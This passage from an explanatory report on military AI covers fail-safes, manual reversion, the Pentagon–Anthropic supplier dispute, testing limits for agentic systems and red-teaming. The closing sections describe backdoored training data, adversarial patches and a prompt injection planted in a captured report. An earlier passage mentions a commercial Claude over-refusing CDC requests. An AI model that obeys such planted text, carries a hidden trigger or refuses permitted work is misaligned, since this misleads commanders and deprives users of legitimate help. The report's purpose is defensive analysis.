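| Classification | Two sources disagree | Label the track "unknown" | The crew has more tracks to examine |
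| Engaging aircraft | The link to headquarters fails | Hold fire unless an aircraft attacks | A hostile aircraft may strike first |
| Engaging ballistic missiles | The link to headquarters fails | Keep firing if a second sensor confirms the track | Missiles seen by one sensor may get through |
| Guiding an interceptor | An operator withdraws consent | Destroy the interceptor in flight | A real missile may get through |
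| Ranking targets | The source data are too old | Withdraw the recommendation | Targeting slows down |

The second sensor in the fourth row guards against false missile tracks like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

An enemy who learns these choices can exploit them. Jamming the link to headquarters would protect the enemy's aircraft during their approach, and a decoy that looked like a missile to both sensors would use up interceptors. Armed forces therefore have reason to keep their safe states secret. But neighbouring countries and airlines would be safer if they knew what a battery does when it loses contact, and the crews have to know. The commanders in 2003 improvised a safe state by putting Patriot launchers on standby, but a single order to bring the launchers to ready ended it.

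### When the picture is wrong

Failures in decision support are harder to notice than a launcher that will not fire, because a display with a dead feed can look much like one with a live feed. Suppose a feed reporting a frigate's position stops while the ship is moving at 10 metres per second. Forty minutes later the frigate may be 24 kilometres away, but its symbol is still at the old position. To avoid misleading users, the display should draw a circle around the symbol with a radius that grows by 600 metres a minute, or remove the symbol after a set time.

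Leaving the last picture frozen on screen after a failure is probably the worst choice, because nothing prompts the staff to doubt it. A blank screen shows them that something is wrong, but it also hides information that is still good. A degraded picture that marks each item's age and source is usually better than either, provided that people act on the marks. CNN reported that commanders at Minab did not act on such marks.

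A dropped feed is easy to handle because software can detect it. But if a vision model labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, no alarm sounds, because every component is working as its engineers intended. A fail-safe can respond only to signs of error such as two sources that disagree, data past a certain age, or an image unlike those the model was trained on. If an error shows none of these signs, the system stays in its normal state.

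Switching off a decision-support system does not undo what it has already done. Suppose a targeting cell's software nominates 40 targets an hour, and at 14:00 the cell discovers that one of its data feeds has been corrupt since 11:00. By then the software has produced up to 120 doubtful nominations, and officers may have passed some of them to pilots. A proper stop would also have to recall the doubtful nominations, which is possible only if the system has recorded which ones used the corrupt feed.

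### Going back to manual working

For most command software, the last resort is going back to manual work. First, someone with the authority has to declare the system unreliable. The staff then mark or discard its recent output, go back to the original sources, plot positions by hand and pass orders by voice. When the software is working again, they have to reconcile its picture with their own before relying on it.

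The first obstacle to manual reversion is capacity. The Army's exercises suggested that about 20 people using Maven can match a cell of more than 2,000. If so, and if the work divides evenly, the same 20 people without Maven could do only around one percent of it. A targeting cell working manually would therefore have to choose its targets carefully and strike very few, and commanders would have to accept that in advance. Maven has also replaced several older systems, and staff can go back to separate terminals only if someone has kept them running.

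Skills may fade as well. People who stop plotting tracks by hand get slower at it, and recruits who join after the software arrives may never learn. There is little evidence on how far this has gone with military AI. Liang reports that a section of the Senate's defence bill, first proposed by the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

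Much of what Maven took over was data collection, and an army loses little if its analysts forget how to copy coordinates from one machine to another. But analysts may have developed some of their judgement by doing that routine work. An analyst who has compared separate terminals for years may have learned what a forged ship track looks like, and it is unclear where a newcomer would learn that now. Anyone who can no longer do the task unaided is also a weaker check on the software when it is running normally.

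Exercises could help show how well staff work without the system. Trainers could switch it off without warning, give the staff a scenario with known answers, and count how many targets they handle in an hour and how many they get wrong. Comparing people who trained before the software arrived with those who trained after it would give a rough measure of how much skill has been lost, although the first group would also be older and more experienced. Each drill takes a day that the unit could have spent practising with the software, so units under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

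### The Anthropic dispute

These fail-safes assume that the armed forces control whether the system is switched off. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fought over whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use its model. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might go further and switch the model off.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of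 enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The first argument could stop applying as models improve, while the second depends on whether Congress updates the law.

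Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

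The department made its written case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and said it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the second claim came from a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

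Anthropic answered the first charge with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The model changes only when a new version replaces it entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government then told the court that its main concern was no longer Anthropic's live access but the danger that the company might deliver a poisoned update.

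Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin observed that many suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Her ruling left the department free to buy its AI from other companies.

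On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses that it considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rehearing is likely, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

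The fear of a poisoned update is reasonable, because a tester may miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, but it is a much weaker reason to single out one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that during oral argument in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit any large model that the Pentagon might buy instead. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models, which left only its distrust of the company.

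The appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude. Officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is about seven months after the removal order, although an injunction in the California case was in force for much of that time. Hegseth's announcement of the ban required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months. The department could not stop using the model immediately, so losing it abruptly in a crisis would have forced the department to work manually, as described above.

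### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement to supply AI for classified systems on 27 February, as the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic. It asked the department to make the deal available to all AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026). In an internal memo that reached the press, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he had a commercial interest in criticizing it. A safety layer is generally software around a model that checks requests or answers and can block them. It could be a stronger limit than Anthropic's written terms if it blocks forbidden uses, but a weaker one if the Pentagon can switch it off.

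Hegseth's January order covers any department contract for AI services, so suppliers that have signed since then have presumably accepted "any lawful use". At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described records that The Intercept had sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

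A supplier that accepts the phrase "any lawful use" without further limits has agreed to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons, because American policy permits such weapons once officials have reviewed them. The supplier has also agreed to follow the rules as they change, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself.

### Whether suppliers should be able to set limits

The president's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that personnel depend on. The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads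 may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

The rule may not have covered Anthropic. It forbids companies to have the *capability* to prevent use, and according to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic had only a promise from its customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the termination clause more broadly, as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Refusals that a company trains into a model are harder to classify. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Although nobody at Anthropic had intervened to block the requests, the effect on the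 user was much the same.

The government's best argument against letting a supplier disable its own model is about responsibility and secure supply. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A supplier also lacks the classified facts that a commander has. Any remote switch would also be a security weakness, because an enemy who broke into the company could use it. A crew under attack would lose the model whether its maker disabled it or the enemy jammed it.

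One argument for supplier limits is that a supplier knows things about its model that the customer may not. In an email to Michael, Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Such limits are like the maximum temperature an engine maker sets, which a pilot would be unwise to ignore but which does not give the maker a veto over air operations. Supplier limits can also cover uses that the law does not yet adequately address. The government remains free to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it do.

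The government has a strong argument against letting a company switch off a military system remotely. In air defence, stopping a system can be more dangerous than letting it run, and a company that cannot see the operation cannot judge when that is the case. Anthropic did not have such a switch and, as far as the court could tell, had not asked for one. A limit that both sides agree on before the system is fielded is more like the boundary that an operator loads before launch. Commanders know about it, can plan around it and can keep another system for the tasks it excludes.

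Such limits have to be precise, however. They would need to specify whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an exception would have required a phone call to Anthropic, which would be too slow for a ship with 30 seconds to respond. Such a limit also depends on the customer's honesty, because a supplier that cannot see how the armed forces use its model will not know if they violate the limit.

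Under the rule against remote switches, a supplier that discovers a serious flaw in a model the armed forces are already using cannot withdraw it. The supplier has to warn the government and wait. This arrangement is sensible if somebody is ready to act on the warning, but NSPM-11 names no official who must decide whether to suspend the model and sets no deadline for the decision.

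## What testing before fielding can establish

Officials rely mostly on test evidence when deciding whether to field a system, or whether to suspend one after a supplier's warning. Testers can present that evidence as an assurance case, which consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument for why the evidence supports them.

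Suppose an army claims that a vision model will label at least 95 percent of vehicles correctly in a coming campaign. Its testers show the model 2,000 aerial photographs of vehicles, and it labels 1,940 correctly, or 97 percent. This result supports the claim only if the photographs resemble what the model will see in the campaign. If the testers took the photographs over a desert in summer and the army fights in a snow-covered forest, the result doesn't support the claim, even though the claim was clear and the testers counted correctly.

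Richard and colleagues regard the argument linking test results to claims as the weak part of the assurance case for AI agents. The paperwork shows when a claim or test is missing, but it usually doesn't show when the argument is bad, because the test report reads the same whether or not the test conditions matched the real ones.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people aboard, shows how much harm a bad assurance case can do. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had missed serious fire hazards.

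An authority outside the test organisation normally decides whether to field a system, and also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, so even a sound assurance case isn't enough on its own. A commander may reasonably accept a system that did badly in tests if the troops have nothing better, as long as the commander knows how badly it did.

### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and sorted them into four groups. They argue that the properties that make agents useful weaken all eight assumptions.

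| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent puts together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | An agent chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | An agent can gain tools and subagents after approval |
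| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Small differences build up over many steps, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Memory and connections change without a declared update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent reorders its priorities as events develop |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass each other free text, which no specification fixes in advance |
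| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Memory, shifting priorities and delegation make it harder to follow |

The first assumption matters because nobody can test every possible input. Testers therefore group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each group. In one of the study's invented scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit, which would change support areas. The other has been screening the main attack, which would go ahead an hour later without protection. A tester who groups both moves as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first would miss the dangerous one.

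Human staff officers also break most of these assumptions, because they remember things, change their priorities and consult whomever they like. Armed forces certify headquarters through exercises anyway, but a headquarters usually has to repeat them after its people rotate or before a new deployment. Officers also tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of an agent may make the same one. The comparison is therefore a better argument for testing agents repeatedly than for trusting a single test.

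### A naval picture that changes between watches

In another of the study's scenarios, an agent builds a naval task group's common operating picture, the shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines in the area. The agent uses surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it detects a gap, it decides which platform to query. It also keeps what it has learned when one watch of sailors hands over to the next.

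Suppose testers want to know how much radar jamming degrades this picture. (The details here and below are invented.) They run 50 trials with jamming and 50 without, and the picture is accurate in 70 percent of the jammed trials and 90 percent of the others. The testers could attribute the difference to the lost radar data if the system used the same sources in every trial, but this agent queries allied reports more often under jamming. If those reports are out of date, part of the 20-point difference comes from the agent's choice of sources, and an agent that queried a patrol aircraft instead might have lost only five points.

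The testers can at least partly separate the two effects afterwards if they record the source and time of every item the agent receives. This is better than making the agent use the same sources every time, which would not test it as the navy would use it. The testers also need to know where the ships really were, because the agent looks for information only to fill gaps it has noticed. They can put a tracking beacon on every vessel on a test range, but not on an enemy submarine.

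Further problems appear at sea, even if the agent has passed all its tests. Suppose a sonar contact fades at 03:00. At 03:40 another appears 15 kilometres away, and the agent infers that it is the same submarine. The officer who takes over at 04:00 sees one continuous track, with nothing to show which part the sensors observed and which part the agent inferred. If there are really two submarines, the agent will also use the mistaken track to decide where to look next.

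After three weeks, the agent's memory holds thousands of observations and inferences that were not there during testing. Its software version is the same, so ordinary procedures do not require a retest, and the navy's records still describe the system that the testers approved. Wiping the memory would restore that system, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that is one of the main reasons for having the agent.

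In this case the testers might be able to defend the more limited claim that the agent keeps an accurate picture from four named sources, provided that the crew clears its memory every 24 hours and the agent labels each inference. The navy would lose some continuity, but the agent at sea would stay much more like the one that was tested.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that documented test practice cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support as its methods mature.

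| Claim | What testers would try to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent can be trusted in one stated role and setting | An enemy will try to push it outside that setting |
| Correct path | Reviewers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks fine | Checking every step takes a lot of labour |
| Enforceable limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | A commander's intent is vaguer than a rule |
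| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | A good average can hide unstable behaviour on some tasks |
| Diagnosis | Testers can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Correction | Withdrawn information disappears from every plan that used it, in time to matter | Copies do damage before the correction reaches them |
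| Composition | The assembled agents match their separate tests, or testers can explain the difference | The number of combinations grows very quickly |
| Interfaces | Testers can observe and probe what the agents pass to each other | Free text has no fixed format to test against |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spreads | Checks catch malformed messages more easily than plausible errors |
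| Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Nobody has validated a threshold for raising the alarm |

The claim about enforceable limits looks the easiest to establish. Testers can check a permission gate that blocks a nomination without an officer's code much as they would ordinary software, because the rule is explicit. The claim about a bounded mission follows a practice from automated driving, where developers state the weather, roads and speeds a car is designed for and test it within those conditions. Military planners can state similar conditions, but an adversary may deliberately create conditions outside them, which motorists do not usually do.

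Testers could use another AI model as a judge to check an agent's path by reading the record of its steps. This would save labour, but the judges make mistakes. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to explore and sort test results, but not for certification.

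Measuring how agents work together is also hard. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs, according to a paper that Richard and colleagues cite. A team that compared two of these designs using only a few runs of each could easily pick the worse one.

The study has important limits. It reviews only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It also relies on interviews with about a dozen experts chosen through personal relationships. It includes no experiments, and many of the methods it proposes come from preprints or other industries and remain untested in command and control. None of the ten claims covers supervisability, the assumption that an operator can control the system. The study leaves that for later research, partly because judging whether operators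 trust an agent too much requires first measuring how the agent performs.

### How much a clean test record can support

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of failing on any one test run. The chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with such a record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 runs.

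The true rate may be far lower, but testers cannot tell that from these runs. If staff had used an agent once for each of the 13,000 targets struck in the Iran war, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant about 13 failures. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose that testers reach 3,000 runs by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, they have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Even if the correlation between runs of the same scenario is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones by a standard approximation, and the limit is about 1 in 90.

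If an agent keeps its memory between test runs, each run affects the next, so the runs are not independent. Clearing the memory each time can make them independent, but the results then describe an agent without experience.

Even independent runs support the limit only for conditions like those in the test. If only 60 of the 3,000 runs included jamming, the limit for jammed conditions is about 1 in 20, however good the overall record is. This is especially important in a crisis, when conditions that were rare in the test may become normal.

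High reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If an agent must complete 20 steps, each step works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the agent will complete the whole task about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). At 100 steps, the figure is 37 percent. For a 20-step task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts, and testers would need roughly 6,000 runs of each step without a failure to support that claim.

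Failures along a real chain are rarely independent. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the 20-step chain would succeed 80 percent of the time, and if failures tend to occur together, it could succeed up to 99 percent of the time. Both figures assume that each step is still 99 percent reliable inside the chain, but a step tested only on clean data may do worse when it receives a slightly wrong answer from the step before.

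### Who tests in the United States

American testing has two main stages. Developmental testers work with the engineers to check whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. This second stage is meant to assess whether the weapon will be useful in combat, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO. A targeting program that passed developmental testing by ranking targets correctly in a laboratory could still fail operational testing because tired officers misread its display.

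The armed services run most of these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office, oversees the operational tests of major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But DOT&E must oversee a programme only if its cost is high enough or an official designates it for oversight, so cheap staff software can go without that oversight even if it affects thousands of strikes.

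The Chief Digital and AI Office both promotes AI across the department and publishes frameworks for testing it. It also leads the team responsible for the assessment framework that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires. The framework is due by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026). A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven, with over 100,000 users, qualifies, but an agent that serves a planning cell of 50 would not, even if it proposed strikes.

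### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant work the law did not require. The memo said that this work slowed the delivery of weapons and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a video, Hegseth said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster" (DefenseScoop).

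The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126, about 20 of them vacant, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The article summarises *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A breakdown by area in GAO's appendix adds up to only 89 posts before the cut and 45 by January 2026, so the reduction may have been somewhat smaller than the totals of 126 and 30 suggest, and partly temporary.

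The remaining staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, for example, which includes the jamming that could mislead an AI system. It also had trouble getting test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had interrupted the contract for managing the data.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Pentagon had cancelled some of these programmes and merged others, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

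The Pentagon then proposed a further cut to the budget for operational test and evaluation, from $336.1 million in fiscal 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Over the same period, the department's total research, development and testing budget would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so the office's share would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to 3 cents. The 2027 request is $236 million below actual spending in 2025, a smaller saving than was promised in the memo.

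Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, Democratic members of the congressional armed services committees, replied in a letter of 12 August 2026 that the cuts endangered troops and could waste money on weapons that did not work (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They pointed out that the defence act for fiscal 2026 obliges the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, and that the department had produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation. They also objected that DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. DOT&E removed all of its public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

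In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove a critical independent check. The Pentagon has a fair point that an office can grow beyond its legal duties and repeat tests the services have already run. But the services want the weapons they test, and DOT&E was useful because it had no such interest.

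### British and NATO practice

Britain has long required safety cases for military equipment. A project team must argue in writing that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment, which gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. Safety cases suit AI agents well because they let reviewers examine the argument that Richard and colleagues consider weakest. But the Nimrod had a safety case too, so the method works only if reviewers are independent and willing to reject the case. The British defence ministry depends heavily on one company, QinetiQ, for its test ranges, so it may find it harder to get a second opinion from people with similar facilities.

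NATO leaves weapons testing mostly to its members, but it has published common methods for assessing command and control. Richard and colleagues use them to ask what a test failure would mean for a headquarters. They consider, for instance, whether commanders understand the situation correctly and decide in time, and whether operators rely on the system only as much as its performance warrants.

Coalitions add a testing problem that no member can solve alone. In another of the study's scenarios, a coalition agent combines the outputs of several countries' systems, each with its own rules of engagement and classification. When a new country connects its system, the approved list of components immediately goes out of date. Each country may have good evidence about its own software, but nobody has tested the new combination. A similar gap arises when an ally adopts an American product. NATO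 acquired its version of Maven within six months of setting out what it needed, and American test results cannot show how the system performs with NATO's data and staff.

### Retesting, expiry dates and staged fielding

Developers release new AI models many times a year. A quick check of a new version will find large problems but can easily miss smaller ones. If the old model failed in 1 percent of runs and the new one fails in 2 percent, testers would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

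Testers can save effort by concentrating on what has changed, but they can't assume the rest of the system is unaffected. For example, a new model may use an old tool differently. Richard and colleagues cite advice from Knack and colleagues to document the whole system instead of each model separately. They also suggest borrowing from the US medical regulator, which lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on a limited range of changes they may make without new approval.

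An agent's memory can change without an update, so checking it needs a different method. One suggestion is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it. The staff periodically give both versions the same sample of real inputs and compare their answers. If the two disagree in 2 percent of cases in the first week and 15 percent in the eighth, the fielded agent's behavior has drifted from what was tested. The change may be an improvement, because only the fielded agent has learned about the campaign, so a person has to examine the disagreements.

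Setting an expiry date for test evidence helps deal with changes that nobody detects. A navy could rule that its evidence lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the model, the data sources or the other agents change. A named officer would then have to order new tests, restrict the agent to simpler tasks or accept the risk in writing. The evidence may expire in the middle of a battle, so the rule needs to allow an extension, which should be short so that undetected changes don't go untested for long.

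Staged fielding produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot. In the first stage, the agent might run alongside the staff without anyone acting on its proposals. One headquarters could then use it for low-risk tasks such as scheduling reconnaissance flights, and it would move on to targeting only after doing well there. Errors in the early stages do little harm, and the logs help testers improve their scenarios. But the 3/*n* limit still applies, and an agent that has spent a year in a quiet headquarters may never have been tested in a crisis.

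### When delay costs lives

Testing takes time, and troops may die while a useful system waits for approval. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what its users intend. The Senate Appropriations Committee also complains, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, of the "lagging pace" at which the armed forces acquire new technology.

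Marines in Iraq urgently requested the armoured trucks known as MRAPs in 2005 as protection against roadside bombs, and the Pentagon did not send large numbers until 2007. The delay was deadly, but most of it came from doubts about the need and the cost, and shorter tests would not have removed that part.

Suppose that new air-defence software would save two lives a month, so delaying it for six months of testing would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, and that the tests would have an 80 percent chance of finding it. On average, the delay would then prevent more deaths than it causes only if the flaw would kill more than 150 people, because 0.1 × 0.8 × 150 = 12.

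The comparison changes if the first month of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw. Delaying fielding for that month leads to two deaths, which is worthwhile if the flaw would kill more than 40 people. The other five months lead to ten more deaths and raise the chance of finding the flaw by only 30 percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if the flaw would kill more than about 333 people. Here, a short test followed by limited fielding may be better than either a long delay or no testing. A longer wait is justified for a flaw that would affect every battery at once or could bring down an airliner.

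Such a calculation is at best approximate, since nobody knows the chance of a hidden flaw before testing. It also counts every life equally, while a commander may feel more responsible for soldiers under attack than for civilians whom a faulty system might kill later. The January memo's general statement that speed matters more cannot settle the question for a particular system.

Better organisation can also reduce the delay. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and make more use of digital twins, which are computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five, and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren.

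## Red-teaming and simulated crises

Ordinary tests check whether a system meets its stated requirements, while a red team looks for ways an enemy could make it fail. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, in which a red team is a group with the authority to emulate a potential adversary's attacks on an organisation. The aim is to improve security by showing what successful attacks do and which defences work. (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency.)

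Suppose software that spots missile launchers in drone footage finds 97 percent of them in an ordinary test. A red team then discovers a cheap camouflage pattern that hides a launcher from the software every time. An enemy who paints the pattern on half its launchers cuts the detection rate to 48.5 percent. The limits that testers calculate from ordinary tests assume that failures occur by chance, but an enemy who has found one failure can repeat it at will.

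Wargames are used to study how people and systems interact. Players take the roles of commanders or governments, make decisions and see how the other side responds. This lets them explore a complex situation, try out responses and practise deciding under uncertainty, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). Launcher software might pass its test and resist every red-team attack, but a wargame might still show that commanders strike too early because the map looks complete. Armed forces can also combine methods, for instance by having a red team play the enemy in a wargame.

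### What a red team attacks

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages DARPA's red-teaming programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that red teams have concentrated too much on the AI model itself. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data that feed the model and the links between them. In a command system, an enemy can target the people who approve the model's proposals as well.

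Corrupted training data can give a model a hidden fault. Suppose someone adds photographs of launchers with a small painted mark to a vision model's training set and labels them all as lorries. The finished model may recognise ordinary launchers and miss only the marked ones, so testing would not reveal the fault unless the test pictures included the mark. A red team therefore has to trace where the data came from and who could have changed them, as well as examine the model.

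An attacker can deceive a model through its sensors without access to its training. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, according to DARPA's *SABER*, and later work did this with physical patches that hide an object from a camera. Most of these demonstrations took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. A patch that worked in the laboratory may fail because of dust or a change of angle, and a system that compares several sensors is harder to fool. Extra sensors help less if one decoy, such as a heated dummy, can deceive both an ordinary camera and a thermal one.

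Language models are also vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text. An enemy could leave behind a report with an instruction for the model to treat a certain convoy as humanitarian. A human analyst would find the instruction strange, but an agent that summarises thousands of captured documents might follow it. A permission gate would not stop the agent from leaving the convoy off a list without reporting the omission. A red team can test for this weakness by planting harmless instructions of the same kind and checking whether the agent's output changes.

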